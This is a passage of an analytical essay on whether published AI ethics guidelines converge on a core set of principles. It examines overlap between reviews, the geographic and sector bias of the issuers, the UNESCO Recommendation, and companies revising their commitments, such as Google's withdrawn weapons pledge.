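| None: four reviews, counting only what each calls core | Fairness |
| Leave out Floridi and Cowls | Fairness, privacy |
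| Treat accountability and responsibility as one | Fairness, privacy, accountability |
| Count every frequent issue in Hagendorff's table, not only the top three | Fairness, privacy, accountability, transparency |
| Treat safety as part of non-maleficence | Fairness, privacy, accountability, transparency, safety |

Gornet and colleagues made all of these choices. They discussed the framework of Floridi and Cowls separately because it starts from principles chosen beforehand. They merged accountability with responsibility, while admitting that the two differ in meaning, and explained that they were "trying to group together rather than separate". Rudschies and colleagues were looking for disagreement and kept principles separate. Both comparisons are reasonable, and both fit Dotan's prediction.

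Merging accountability with responsibility is the most doubtful of these steps. In *Unravelling Responsible AI*, Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2025) examined how systematic reviews use the phrase "responsible AI". They found that people use "responsible" and "responsibility" with different connotations, and often use "responsible AI" as a synonym for other terms. A shared theme called responsibility could therefore include both a promise to compensate victims and a promise to behave well in general.

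### Ten reviews in one table

In a third comparison, *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues put ten reviews side by side, each covering between six and 200 texts. They list from three "converging" principles for a review (Hagendorff) to ten (Zeng and colleagues). No principle appears by name in all ten lists. Fairness or justice is missing only from the list for Franzke's 2022 review of 70 guidelines, whose leading principles were transparency, privacy, accountability and safety. Accountability is missing by name from three lists. The lists for Jobin and colleagues and for Laine and colleagues have responsibility instead. The list for Floridi and colleagues includes accountability under explicability, so on a generous reading accountability is in all ten.

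Four reviews share one principle, seven share five, and ten share none or one, depending on how one reads "responsibility" and "explicability".

Papademas and colleagues also had to make the choices that Dotan described. They reused most of the reviews from an earlier comparison, removed one because it was an empirical study, and added a newer one. They then picked the seven most frequent principles to compare with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group had written for the European Commission. They adopted the European list, although it had no counterpart to responsibility, which was among their seven.

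Several rows of the table do not contain what the heading suggests:

- The ten topics of Zeng and colleagues are the ones they chose to search for. Their own finding was that most of the 27 lists did not discuss AGI or superintelligence, yet "AGI/ASI" stands in the table as a point of convergence.
- Attard-Frost and colleagues fixed four principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) before they read 47 guidelines, so those four were bound to be the result.
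- Laine and colleagues reviewed 93 academic articles about auditing AI and sorted their terms under eight principles. They then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity for completeness, although none of the articles explicitly mentioned them. The resulting eleven names are the same as Jobin's eleven.

*Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021), which the table dates to 2022, reviews 27 academic publications. Khan and colleagues left "principles" and "guidelines" out of their search terms because those words brought up too much irrelevant material. Their final search looked for articles on AI ethics that mention challenges, barriers, limitations or resistance. The 27 publications include Jobin's review, Hagendorff's review and Floridi's *AI4People*, which also have their own rows in the table, so the table counts them twice. Jobin's review is the only source supporting freedom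 or solidarity in Khan's results.

### How far the reviews read the same documents

Even reviews that never cite each other may have read the same texts. Gornet and colleagues published a grid that gives the number of documents each pair of collections has in common, and it makes the overlap easy to work out. (The grid has 83 documents for Jobin and 37 for Fjeld, each one off from the number the reviewers themselves gave.)

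Jobin's set of 83 documents contains 18 of Hagendorff's 21 and 20 of Fjeld's 37. Hagendorff therefore adds three documents and Fjeld adds 17. These additions could share up to three documents, so the three reviews together cover between 100 and 103 different documents, although their sizes add up to 141. The six documents of Floridi and Cowls are all already included.

The same applies to later reviews. Attard-Frost's set includes 31 of Fjeld's 37 documents. The review by Corrêa and colleagues is not in the grid, but one of its two starting points was the AlgorithmWatch collection, which contains 74 of Jobin's 83 documents. Others had already listed every document in Gornet's own collection.

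Repeated readings of the same texts are still useful as a check on the coding. Hagendorff and Jobin use different rules on mostly the same documents, and both find privacy, fairness and accountability among the most common themes, which is good evidence that these themes are really in the texts. But Hagendorff's review adds only three documents to the evidence of how many institutions agree.

Lionel Tidjon and Foutse Khomh's 2022 review is close to independent of the others in the grid. Of its 29 documents, only three are in Jobin's set, two in Fjeld's and three in Hagendorff's. According to Gornet and colleagues, transparency came first in this review, as it did in Jobin's, and it is one of the seven reviews in which they found all five common themes. The sample is small, and only 15 of the 29 documents met Gornet's criteria for inclusion, but the review is better confirmation of Jobin's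 result than several larger reviews that share most of their documents with Jobin's.

### Documents that borrow from each other

Two documents can also agree because one issuer copied the other. In the clearest case, the OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and in June ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text. A review that includes both documents counts each OECD principle twice.

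The G20 endorsement extended the OECD's text to governments that had had no vote on it, since China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa belonged to the G20 but not to the OECD. Other governments, including Israel and the United Kingdom, have since built on the same principles in their own guidance. The number of endorsements has grown, but the principles have been worked out only once. That matters for any argument that they must be right because so many people reached them.

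Harrison (2024) looked for influence between two larger powers by comparing EU and US documents on AI ethics from 2018 to 2023. The American approach had come to resemble the European one substantially, above all in the idea of "trustworthy AI". Harrison attributes this mainly to emulation, in which one government takes another as a model, and to competition between them, but similar documents don't prove either. The United States and most EU members belong to the OECD, so some of the resemblance could come from a text that both sides helped to write. Harrison also started from a theory that the EU shapes others' norms, which makes European influence the first explanation to come to mind.

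Search methods can increase the share of borrowed material. Jobin and colleagues followed up references, which is a sensible way to find texts that Google misses, but it leads by design to documents whose authors knew of each other.

However, borrowing from the OECD principles, the best-known case of borrowing, cannot explain Jobin's result. The search ended in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted them, and transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy were already the most common themes. The issuers may have copied from earlier lists, such as the Asilomar principles of 2017.

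### A stable centre and an unsettled edge

Dotan's argument is about a *unique* set of principles. Lists can differ in some principles and still share a core. If that core stays the same when the documents and methods change, the lack of a unique list matters less.

As a rough test, the first column of figures below counts how many of the ten reviews in Papademas's table name each heading among their leading principles, with close synonyms merged. The second column counts only Jobin, Fjeld, Hagendorff, Franzke and Corrêa. It leaves out Khan and Laine, who reviewed academic literature, and Zeng, Attard-Frost and Floridi, who chose their headings largely in advance.

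| Heading | All ten reviews | The remaining five |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability or responsibility | 9 | 5 |
| Fairness or justice | 9 | 4 |
| Privacy | 8 | 5 |
| Transparency | 8 | 4 |
| Safety or non-maleficence | 7 | 4 |
| Human control or autonomy | 4 | 2 |
| Beneficence or human values | 4 | 1 |

Five headings rank clearly above the rest in both columns. The transparency and safety rows each have one gap in the second column, both for Hagendorff. These gaps are less serious than they look, because Hagendorff found the two issues in roughly 70% of guidelines but named only the top three issues as minimum requirements. Merging synonyms helped all the headings, and the five reviews still share many documents, so this is not a strict test.

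Rudschies and colleagues also checked the four earlier reviews against their own reading of 40 guidelines, looking up every principle that any of the reviews had called core. All but one appear in more than 60% of the guidelines, from transparency at 97.5% down to the promotion of human values at 62.5%. The exception is autonomy, at 35%, which Floridi and Cowls took from medical ethics. So the reviews mostly left out different common principles, and seldom called a rare one core.

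This partly answers Dotan. Readers will expect the five headings, whichever review they use. But the reviews differ on where the list ends, which is a problem for anyone who needs a closed list to write into a regulation or hold companies to.

Reviews differ on how common sustainability is and whether to include it as a principle. Jobin and colleagues found it in 17% of their documents, *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* found it in 22%, and Gornet's keyword search found it in 36%. Attard-Frost and colleagues made it one of their four principles from the outset. Fjeld and colleagues left it out because too few of their documents discussed it, and Rudschies and colleagues quote them as saying that people "frequently asked" why it was missing. Sustainability is not among the five most stable headings, so a regulator who adopted only those would have a list that doesn't mention the energy AI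 uses.

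## Who wrote the documents and who is missing

The five stable headings come from documents written mostly in a few rich countries. The table below shows where the documents in the two largest hand-coded reviews came from.

| Origin | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Corrêa and colleagues (200 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 24 |
| Germany | 3 | 20 |
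| Canada | 1 | 11 |
| Japan | 4 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 11 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America | 0 | 7 |
| Africa | 0 | 1 |

Jobin and colleagues collected 84 documents, of which 34 (40%) came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Another 19 came from EU institutions and organisations in EU member states. African and South American countries are represented only as members of international bodies.

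Corrêa and colleagues collected more than twice as many documents, but 132 of the 200 still came from western Europe (63) and North America (69). Two came from India and Africa, which together have more than a third of the world's people.

Even reviewers who aimed for diversity ended up with a similar imbalance. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, made diversity one of their three selection criteria and found documents on every inhabited continent. They counted 521 mentions of principles from 29 countries. The United States has 167 of these, the United Kingdom 53, and South Africa, the only African country, six. All six probably come from one text by the institute Research ICT Africa, on how to include sub-Saharan Africa in global AI ethics. (Tidjon and Khomh describe their set as 100 documents and websites, but Gornet and colleagues' grid gives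 it only 29. The small overlap with other reviews reported earlier may therefore hold for only part of the set.)

More men than women seem to have written the documents, but the evidence is weak. In Corrêa's set, 132 of the 200 documents (66%) name no author. The other 68 name 830 people, an average of 12 per document. Software that infers gender from a first name and a likely nationality classed 549 of these people as men and 281 as women, a ratio of about two to one. A few long author lists could have a large effect on that ratio, and the share of men among the unnamed authors could be higher or lower.

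### Why so few documents come from elsewhere

Part of the gap comes from how the reviewers searched. Jobin's and Corrêa's teams read only European languages, and Jobin's team searched Google only in English. Fjeld's team accepted documents in Chinese, according to Dotan. None of the three reviews could have included documents from a ministry that published only in Arabic or Hindi.

Language can't fully explain the gap, though, because governments in India, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana publish in English. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that unrepresentative databases and their own unfamiliarity with where to look also contributed. Later reviewers who start from an existing catalogue are likely to overlook the documents missing from it.

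A search for guidelines also misses debates about AI ethics that take other forms in some countries. Corrêa and colleagues found one African document, but they point to research showing that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states have data protection and privacy laws, and to a body of academic work on AI ethics in Africa. The AlgorithmWatch inventory lists far fewer guidelines from China than from the United States or the EU, but much of the Chinese debate takes place in journals. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Zhu, 2022) found 262 articles on AI ethics in leading Chinese social science journals, nearly all from 2019 and 2020. Those articles have some influence on policy, since prominent scholars hold most of the seats on the committees that draft China's official principles.

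Some countries started writing AI policies later than others. About 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, and the African Union had published a continental strategy a year earlier. A new review would find more African documents than Corrêa's did.

A more thorough search would probably still find fewer guidelines from Africa than from Europe, because part of the gap exists because fewer were written. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* describes shortages of trained staff, computing power and basic internet access. Only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Governments with few AI specialists have few people to write principles or to send to the meetings where others write them.

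### Dotan's second doubt

Dotan doubts that reviewers would ever agree on a unique core set of principles. Even if they did, Dotan thinks adopting it everywhere would be a mistake because of who wrote the documents.

Most of the documents come from North America and Europe, and Dotan adds that even there, men wrote most of them. Nobody has figures on the authors' race, religion or sexual orientation, but Dotan expects little variety. People affected by AI systems probably also had little say in the documents.

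Dotan uses word counts by Zeng and colleagues, which show that companies mentioned privacy and security less than other issuers did, governments mentioned accountability less, and academic and non-profit bodies mentioned collaboration less. Each kind of issuer may be playing down the topics that are awkward for it. A core set of principles drawn from these documents would therefore represent a small elite. Requiring everyone to adopt it would impose that elite's principles on large populations and increase existing imbalances of power.

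The geographical premise is solid. The premise about awkward topics is weaker, because the counts cover only 27 lists split among three groups, and an issuer may leave out a topic without meaning to avoid it.

A principle's origin does not settle whether it is valid. A rule against refusing someone a loan because of their skin colour is no worse for having been written in California. But Dotan's complaint is mainly about power. Even if every principle on a list is sound, the list can omit what matters most to people who had no part in writing it. The people who wrote it are also likely to have the most say in how others interpret it.

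Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, notes that non-Western countries may criticise existing AI ethics and regulation as a new form of colonialism. A government that sees a principle this way may refuse to apply it because of its origin, even if the principle is good.

Deferring to local culture has its own dangers. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses*, Pak-Hang Wong argues that malign actors can escape an ethical demand by claiming that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or holds a conflicting one, such as a belief that state intervention is good.

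Zhu's review shows why such claims need checking. Privacy was the issue the Chinese articles discussed most, appearing in 99 of the 262. The articles show what scholars think, not what the public thinks, but they are enough to cast doubt on the common opinion that privacy is not a concern in China.

One response is to judge AI by human rights, which most states have already accepted in treaties. An official who cites local culture to excuse mass surveillance then has to explain why the state's own treaty commitments do not apply. But critics have long said that supposedly universal human rights have failed to accommodate local cultures and values, as Wong recounts in the chapter *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights*. Dotan makes the same complaint about AI principles. Canca (2019) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration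 of Human Rights is a shortcut that does not solve the problem.

### Does a wider sample change the list?

If the missing regions would have chosen different principles, their own documents should show it. Haidar's *Ethics Without Teeth?* allows a rough test, because its regional comparison of national declarations gives about equal weight to Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas.

Haidar found that the most common principles differ by region. Every European declaration mentions transparency. In the Americas, security is the most common principle, mentioned in 88% of declarations, and half mention economic development. Every Asian declaration mentions safety, security and accountability. Africa is the only region where more than half of the declarations mention inclusion, and the only one where more than half mention autonomy.

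As with privacy and fairness, these percentages do not always match Haidar's appendix. The appendix supports the finding on inclusion, which appears in some form in five of the eight African texts but only two of the eight European ones. It does not support the finding on autonomy, which it doesn't list by name for any African text. The nearest match, human oversight, appears in three African texts.

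Sustainability shows the largest change from the earlier reviews. Jobin and colleagues found it in 14 of 84 documents, whereas Haidar's appendix mentions sustainability, the environment or the planet for about half of its 33 national and African Union texts. The increase is more likely due to the texts' later dates, or to governments having issued most of them, than to the addition of more regions. Region is probably not the reason because the European texts mention the subject about as often as the Asian ones and slightly more often than the African ones.

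Some principles are particular to one place. Indonesia's strategy includes Pancasila, the five principles of the Indonesian state, which begin with belief in one God and end with social justice. Kenya's includes the preservation of culture. Other principles appear in more than one region, even though they look regional. Both the African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Poland's AI policy include sovereignty.

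Close allies also differ beyond the most common themes. In Corrêa's data, the top five themes are the same in the United States and the United Kingdom, but the sixth in the United States is the group that includes freedom and autonomy (38%), while the sixth in the United Kingdom is the group that includes cooperation and fair competition (46%). A regional difference lower down a list is therefore weak evidence of a deep cultural divide.

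#### African principles and Ubuntu

Two African bills from 2023 include many of the principles common in published guidelines. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, the Nigerian bill requires respect for human rights, transparency, fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. The Kenyan bill names the public good, safety and security, privacy, accountability, and diversity and inclusion.

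The African Union's strategy departs further from the earlier lists. It includes African values such as Ubuntu, the idea that a person is a person through other people. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose, from minimal to unacceptable. The African Union instead sorts risks by what they threaten, with separate categories for the environment, faults in AI systems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and African values. The last category includes the erosion of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity. A review that counted headings would record privacy and non-discrimination in this strategy but might have no theme for the loss of indigenous knowledge.

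#### Guidelines from Asia

In the most direct study of the question, *Non-western AI ethics guidelines*, Hongladarom and Bandasak tried to survey every non-Western guideline available in English or Thai. They concluded that the guidelines look universal because they keep the language of Western ones, but contain distinctive cultural elements. Many, for example, tell developers to "be ethical" without explaining what that requires. Developers in Bangkok and Riyadh have to interpret the instruction using what they already believe, so they could follow it in different ways. In a later account of the study, Hongladarom adds that several principles beyond the common core appear in only a few guidelines.

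Thailand's guideline suggests one reason for the familiar wording. In *The Thailand national AI ethics guideline*, Hongladarom (2021) says Thailand wants to join the more advanced economies while keeping its traditional values, and finds that the guideline has not resolved the tension between these aims. A government in that position has a reason to use internationally recognised headings, whether or not they best express what its citizens care about.

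Regional standards may have the same effect. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, has a voluntary guide with seven principles, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics frameworks in SEA* (2025) summarises as transparency and explainability, fairness, safety, human-centricity, privacy, accountability and robustness. These include all five stable headings.

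Chinese sources agree on many of the topics but differ in emphasis. Zhu describes three government-backed documents that contain the five principles Jobin and colleagues found most often. All three also contain "diversity and inclusivity" and "open and sharing", which concern cooperation across disciplines and borders. In the journal articles, privacy comes first, equality second (95 articles), and threats to human agency third (88). The third topic includes whether a person could marry an AI and whether an AI could be a moral agent. Transparency, the most common theme in Jobin's review, comes tenth (37).

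Scholars can also focus on different problems within a familiar topic. The Chinese articles often discuss inequality between social groups, such as unequal access to AI or the growth of monopolies, and mention racist or sexist systems only briefly. Their most frequent example of unfair treatment is online shops that use customer profiles to charge people different prices for the same product. These articles are only loosely comparable with guidelines, because an article can discuss a problem without proposing a principle.

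Wider sampling makes the list of principles longer and changes its order, but it seldom removes one of the five headings. This weakens the suspicion that the five are merely Western preferences. Dotan's objection still largely holds, because the newer issuers may have adopted headings that others had already made standard, and because a core drawn from the older documents would omit the principles they add, such as inclusion or the protection of indigenous knowledge.

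### Negotiating a list instead of surveying one

Jobin and colleagues wanted countries to harmonise their AI policies without erasing cultural and moral differences, and thought this would take deliberation among people from different regions. A survey can't provide that deliberation, because it gives the most weight to whoever published most, and the organisations it covers don't have to answer objections. In a negotiation between states, a country that has published nothing can still propose wording or refuse it.

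The largest such negotiation produced UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO appointed an international group of experts in 2020 to write a draft, government representatives negotiated the text in 2021, and all 193 member states adopted it that November.

Zhu describes a dispute during the drafting. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, who led the work on the *Beijing AI Principles* and whose word counts Dotan used. Zeng wanted "harmonious symbiosis" between humans and AI to be a core value. Zeng thought that human-centred principles neglect nature and would become inappropriate if AI systems were ever conscious or moral agents. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives supported the proposal, but others would not accept the word "harmony" or the phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind".

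The final text includes the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". It also keeps part of the original idea by saying that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment. According to the account Zhu cites, experts from various countries saw this as a real inclusion of non-Western values.

Through negotiation, an idea from Chinese philosophy influenced a text that every member adopted. That could not have happened in Jobin's review, which included no Chinese documents. But the delegates reached agreement by replacing a distinctive idea with a phrase that hardly any government would oppose. Negotiation also fills only some of the gaps that Dotan describes, because it gives a voice to governments but not necessarily to the people whom AI systems affect.

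UNESCO's members agreed on a Recommendation that covers all five stable headings, as well as human oversight, inclusion, sustainable development and the environment, according to Haidar's appendix. A 2025 declaration by BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is a useful comparison because no Western government took part. Haidar's list for the declaration includes transparency, accountability, privacy and safety, as well as decent work and digital sovereignty, but it includes fairness only as fair competition.

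### What states have done with the Recommendation

The Recommendation does not bind UNESCO's member states, so its effect depends on what governments choose to do. UNESCO has produced two tools to help them. The first, a readiness assessment, examines a country's laws, institutions and skills, and dozens of governments have begun or completed one. The second, an Ethical Impact Assessment, examines individual AI systems. Haidar reports that complaints of algorithmic discrimination in Germany's public sector fell by 32% after the country adopted the second, but cites no source for the figure. Even if the figure is correct, the fall could have other causes.

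In June 2025 UNESCO held a forum in Bangkok to encourage more countries to act on the Recommendation. Analysts quoted in The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025) thought the Recommendation was still far from being a universal framework that people could act on, partly because of the AI race between the United States and China.

The United States issued more of the surveyed documents than any other country, but it had no vote on the Recommendation because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, raising the membership from 193 to 194. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again, but under UNESCO's rules it remains a member until 31 December 2026.

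The withdrawal is part of a wider US retreat from international organisations. In January 2026 the White House ordered the United States to leave 66 of them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026). The Recommendation's text and its status for other members will stay the same, but the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, will no longer take part when UNESCO's members discuss how to apply or revise it.

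## How organisations choose among principles

States that negotiate a common text have to accept some wording they would not have chosen. A company or ministry that writes its own list can leave out whatever is inconvenient. Hundreds of lists are already in print, so it can probably also find one that suits it without changes.

### Ethics shopping and ethics washing

In 2019 Luciano Floridi called the cherry-picking of principles "ethics shopping". An organisation does this when it chooses, adapts or revises principles to justify what it already does. The honest alternative would be to measure its conduct against a public standard and change the conduct where it falls short.

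Organisations engage in ethics washing when they make misleading claims or take superficial measures to look more ethical than they are. This can happen without cherry-picking, as when a company endorses the whole UNESCO Recommendation and then ignores it. A company that publishes a short list of easy principles and keeps them all has cherry-picked, but it is not ethics washing.

Critics often use the term "ethics washing" more broadly than Floridi does. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines it as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. Floridi treats the attempt to avoid regulation as a separate fault, which he calls ethics lobbying.

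Cherry-picking is easy because almost none of the published lists is binding. An organisation can pick a convenient list, drop an item from it, or keep a principle's name and change what it covers. For example, most issuers take accountability to mean that developers answer for their systems, but Corrêa and colleagues found some, including the software company Sage, that also place responsibility on users and even on algorithms. Google says on a policy page that people have come to associate "AI responsibility" with avoiding risks, and adds improving lives and tackling social and scientific problems as a second aspect. By that definition, releasing a useful product is partly an act of responsibility. There is a case for the addition, since doctors also have a duty to do good as well as to avoid harm, but it also suits Google's interests as a company that sells AI.

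Floridi thought that much of the variety among lists was only in the wording. But loose wording still lets an organisation pick and combine principles from different lists, and makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether two companies follow the same principles.

### What each sector mentions

If organisations choose principles to suit themselves, different sectors should favour different ones, and to some extent they do. In the 200 documents reviewed by Corrêa and colleagues, governments most often mention transparency (89.5%), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups fairness (88.2%).

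The sectors are less divided than these figures make them seem. The figures amount to about 43 of 48 government documents, 42 of 48 company documents and 30 of 34 civil society documents. The article gives only the leading principle for each sector, so transparency could be a close second among companies. All three principles are also among the most common in the whole collection, so most documents from outside a sector mention its leading principle too.

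Dotan used keyword counts by Zeng and colleagues to suggest that organisations play down topics that are awkward for them. These counts are more suggestive, but the comparison uses only ten company texts, including two each from Microsoft and IBM, and four government ones. The group of academic and non-profit texts includes the principles of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies. Zeng and colleagues only guess at the motive, saying that companies "maybe" mention privacy and security less because these topics are sensitive for them.

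The sharpest contrasts come from *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, in which Rudschies and colleagues sorted 40 guidelines by who issued them. The table gives the number of guidelines that mention each principle, calculated from the published percentages. Contestability means people can challenge a decision.

| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Expert bodies (14) | Companies (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
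| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Human and citizen rights | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Contestability | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Companies mention privacy about as often as the others here, which seems to contradict Zeng's result, but the two studies measured different things. Rudschies and colleagues recorded whether a guideline mentions privacy, while Zeng and colleagues also counted how often the words came up. A company can list privacy but write little about it. With samples this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

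Rudschies and colleagues noticed that companies favour principles for which a technical fix exists, as Hagendorff had suggested, and principles that the law already covers, such as privacy, non-discrimination and safety. A company gives up very little by promising what the law already requires. No company lists freedom as a separate principle, although five endorse human rights in general, which include freedom. It is still odd that most companies list privacy separately but none does the same for freedom.

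These omissions also mean that the more company documents a reviewer includes, the less likely principles such as freedom are to count as part of a common core. Freedom appears in 19 of the 40 guidelines, just under half. Without the company documents, it would appear in 19 of 28, and democracy and contestability would also appear in more than half.

### Narrower lists from companies

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, measured differences between sectors with a larger sample. They collected 112 English-language documents from January 2016 to July 2019, with 54 from public bodies, 26 from companies and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), including universities. They scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 if it only touched on it and 2 if it discussed it substantively. Two people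 coded every document separately, then spent more than 40 hours in total settling their differences.

Public bodies covered 16.6 of the 25 topics on average, NGOs 15.5 and companies 12. The company documents were also shorter, averaging 14 pages against 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs, which could account for part of the gap.

Companies scored an average of 0.76 for depth across all 25 topics, and the other two sectors scored 1.02. But when Schiff and colleagues left out the topics that a document didn't mention, all three sectors scored about the same, between 1.5 and 1.63. Companies seem to have been selective more than generally superficial, since they chose fewer topics but covered those about as fully as the other sectors did. However, the scoring was lenient towards short texts, as a single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2.

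The sectors also differed in how they wrote their documents. About three quarters of the company documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group, while about three quarters of the public-sector ones drew on a wider group of contributors. More than half of the public-sector documents discussed in detail how some law applies to AI, compared with a third of the NGO documents and a fifth of the company ones.

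Public bodies, like companies, issue lists that reflect their interests. They gave much more attention to economic growth and unemployment than the other sectors did, but not correspondingly more to inequality or human rights. Schiff and colleagues concluded that governments also follow an economic logic, and that they usually admit it more openly than companies do.

Even so, five topics ranked high in all three sectors: social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. The leading topics would therefore stay much the same if a reviewer left out any one sector. A comment on downes.ca suggests that the apparent consensus on AI ethics is "probably an illusion" created by an imbalance in who writes the principles, including the industries they work in. The sector data do not support the part about industries.

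### Would honest differences look the same?

Organisations with different duties and expertise would produce much the same pattern without cherry-picking. A government is responsible for elections and courts, so it has reason to mention democracy and the rule of law, whereas a company that makes translation software has little to do with either. Companies know a lot about making software reliable and may simply write about what they know. NGOs often act as watchdogs, which would explain why they mention accountability and misuse.

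Schiff and colleagues discuss this explanation alongside two others. Sectors may disagree about whether experts or the public should decide ethical questions, and companies may use ethical language to signal a concern that they do not act on. In an earlier paper on the same documents, *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance* (2020), Schiff, Biddle and colleagues distinguished six motives, which can overlap, for publishing such texts. They consider it difficult to attribute any one motive to a particular organisation.

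Companies have less excuse for omitting some principles than others. People don't expect a software company to defend the constitution, but only those who build or run a system can explain its decisions or provide a way to challenge them. In the table above, two companies mention sustainability, although companies decide how much energy their own systems use. Half mention explainability, and only one mentions contestability. A company might answer that appeals are a matter for its customers, such as the bank that uses its credit-scoring program. That is sometimes right, but we can't tell when by counting principles.

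Changes over time are better evidence. An organisation's duties and expertise usually change slowly, while its interests can change in weeks, for instance when it sees a new market or a new government takes office. If it loosens its principles soon afterwards, just where they conflict with its new interests, cherry-picking is the more likely explanation. If it keeps a principle that has begun to cost it money, that counts against cherry-picking. Interviews with the drafters, which Schiff and colleagues recommend, could also help, especially if they revealed which items the drafters had rejected.

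### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google has made and withdrawn a specific pledge, under different kinds of pressure. In 2018 it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April and dozens resigned in May. On 7 June the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles, and Digital Trends quoted him as saying they were "not theoretical concepts" but "concrete standards". Google also decided not to renew the Maven contract.

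The seven objectives in Google's *AI Principles* were mostly the familiar ones, such as avoiding unfair bias, building for safety, being accountable to people and protecting privacy. What set the document apart was a list of applications that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
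- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

A later edition ends with the remark that "this list may evolve".

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its *AI Principles*. In a post titled *Responsible AI*, it announced three new tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together". Google removed the items on weapons and surveillance and softened the other two. It now promises to weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks and to stay consistent with international law and human rights. The new version adds "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence.

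The post justifies the revision on the grounds that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was a global competition for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead and work with companies to support national security. But the post doesn't mention the pledges it removed. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson pointed to the same post. The office of US Senator Markey objected in a letter to Google that the post came no closer to acknowledging the change than a vague phrase about pursuing AI responsibly. The privacy group EPIC, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), called the change a broken promise.

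The timing fits cherry-picking. Google made the pledge when the main pressure came from its own staff, and dropped it when military work had become more attractive and a new administration had just taken office. Google may instead have sincerely concluded that democracies need the best AI for their defence. Its silence about the old pledges makes this less convincing, because a company persuaded by that argument would have had good reason to explain it.

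It is less clear whether the case meets Floridi's definition, which requires principles fitted to existing conduct. The new text permits work that the old one ruled out. The senator's letter cites a 2021 *Wired* article headlined "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon". The headline suggests that Google was interested in defence contracts well before the revision, but it does not show that Google had broken the pledge.

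Google (2026) states in its progress report that the revised principles still guide its work and that it updated them to reflect its latest understanding of opportunities and risks. The reviews could easily have missed what changed. For instance, the 17 themes used by Corrêa and colleagues don't include one for weapons, so a coder comparing the two versions would have had no separate theme for recording the loss of the weapons pledge.

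### Changes at other companies in 2026

Other AI companies also revised their commitments in 2026, though mostly in safety policies, which are more detailed than lists of principles. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards the company must have to how dangerous its models could be. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure, but the article is a brief second-hand account and weak evidence of the motive. It also reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic at around the same time for refusing to let its technology be used in autonomous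 weapons. So the company apparently loosened one commitment under commercial pressure and kept another despite losing a major customer over it. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain both decisions, unless Anthropic expected the refusal to improve its reputation.

Voss also describes OpenAI following its own rules even though this disrupted some customers. In August 2026 the company paused its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, after researchers rated the model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of a task.

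Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs then, on 12 September, endorsed a slower pace of development and put safety ahead of growth even at a cost. An endorsement is only a statement, and a delayed release would be stronger evidence. Still, these cases rule out the simplest form of the suspicion, that companies only ever change their commitments to make them easier to keep.

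### Would a core list prevent cherry-picking?

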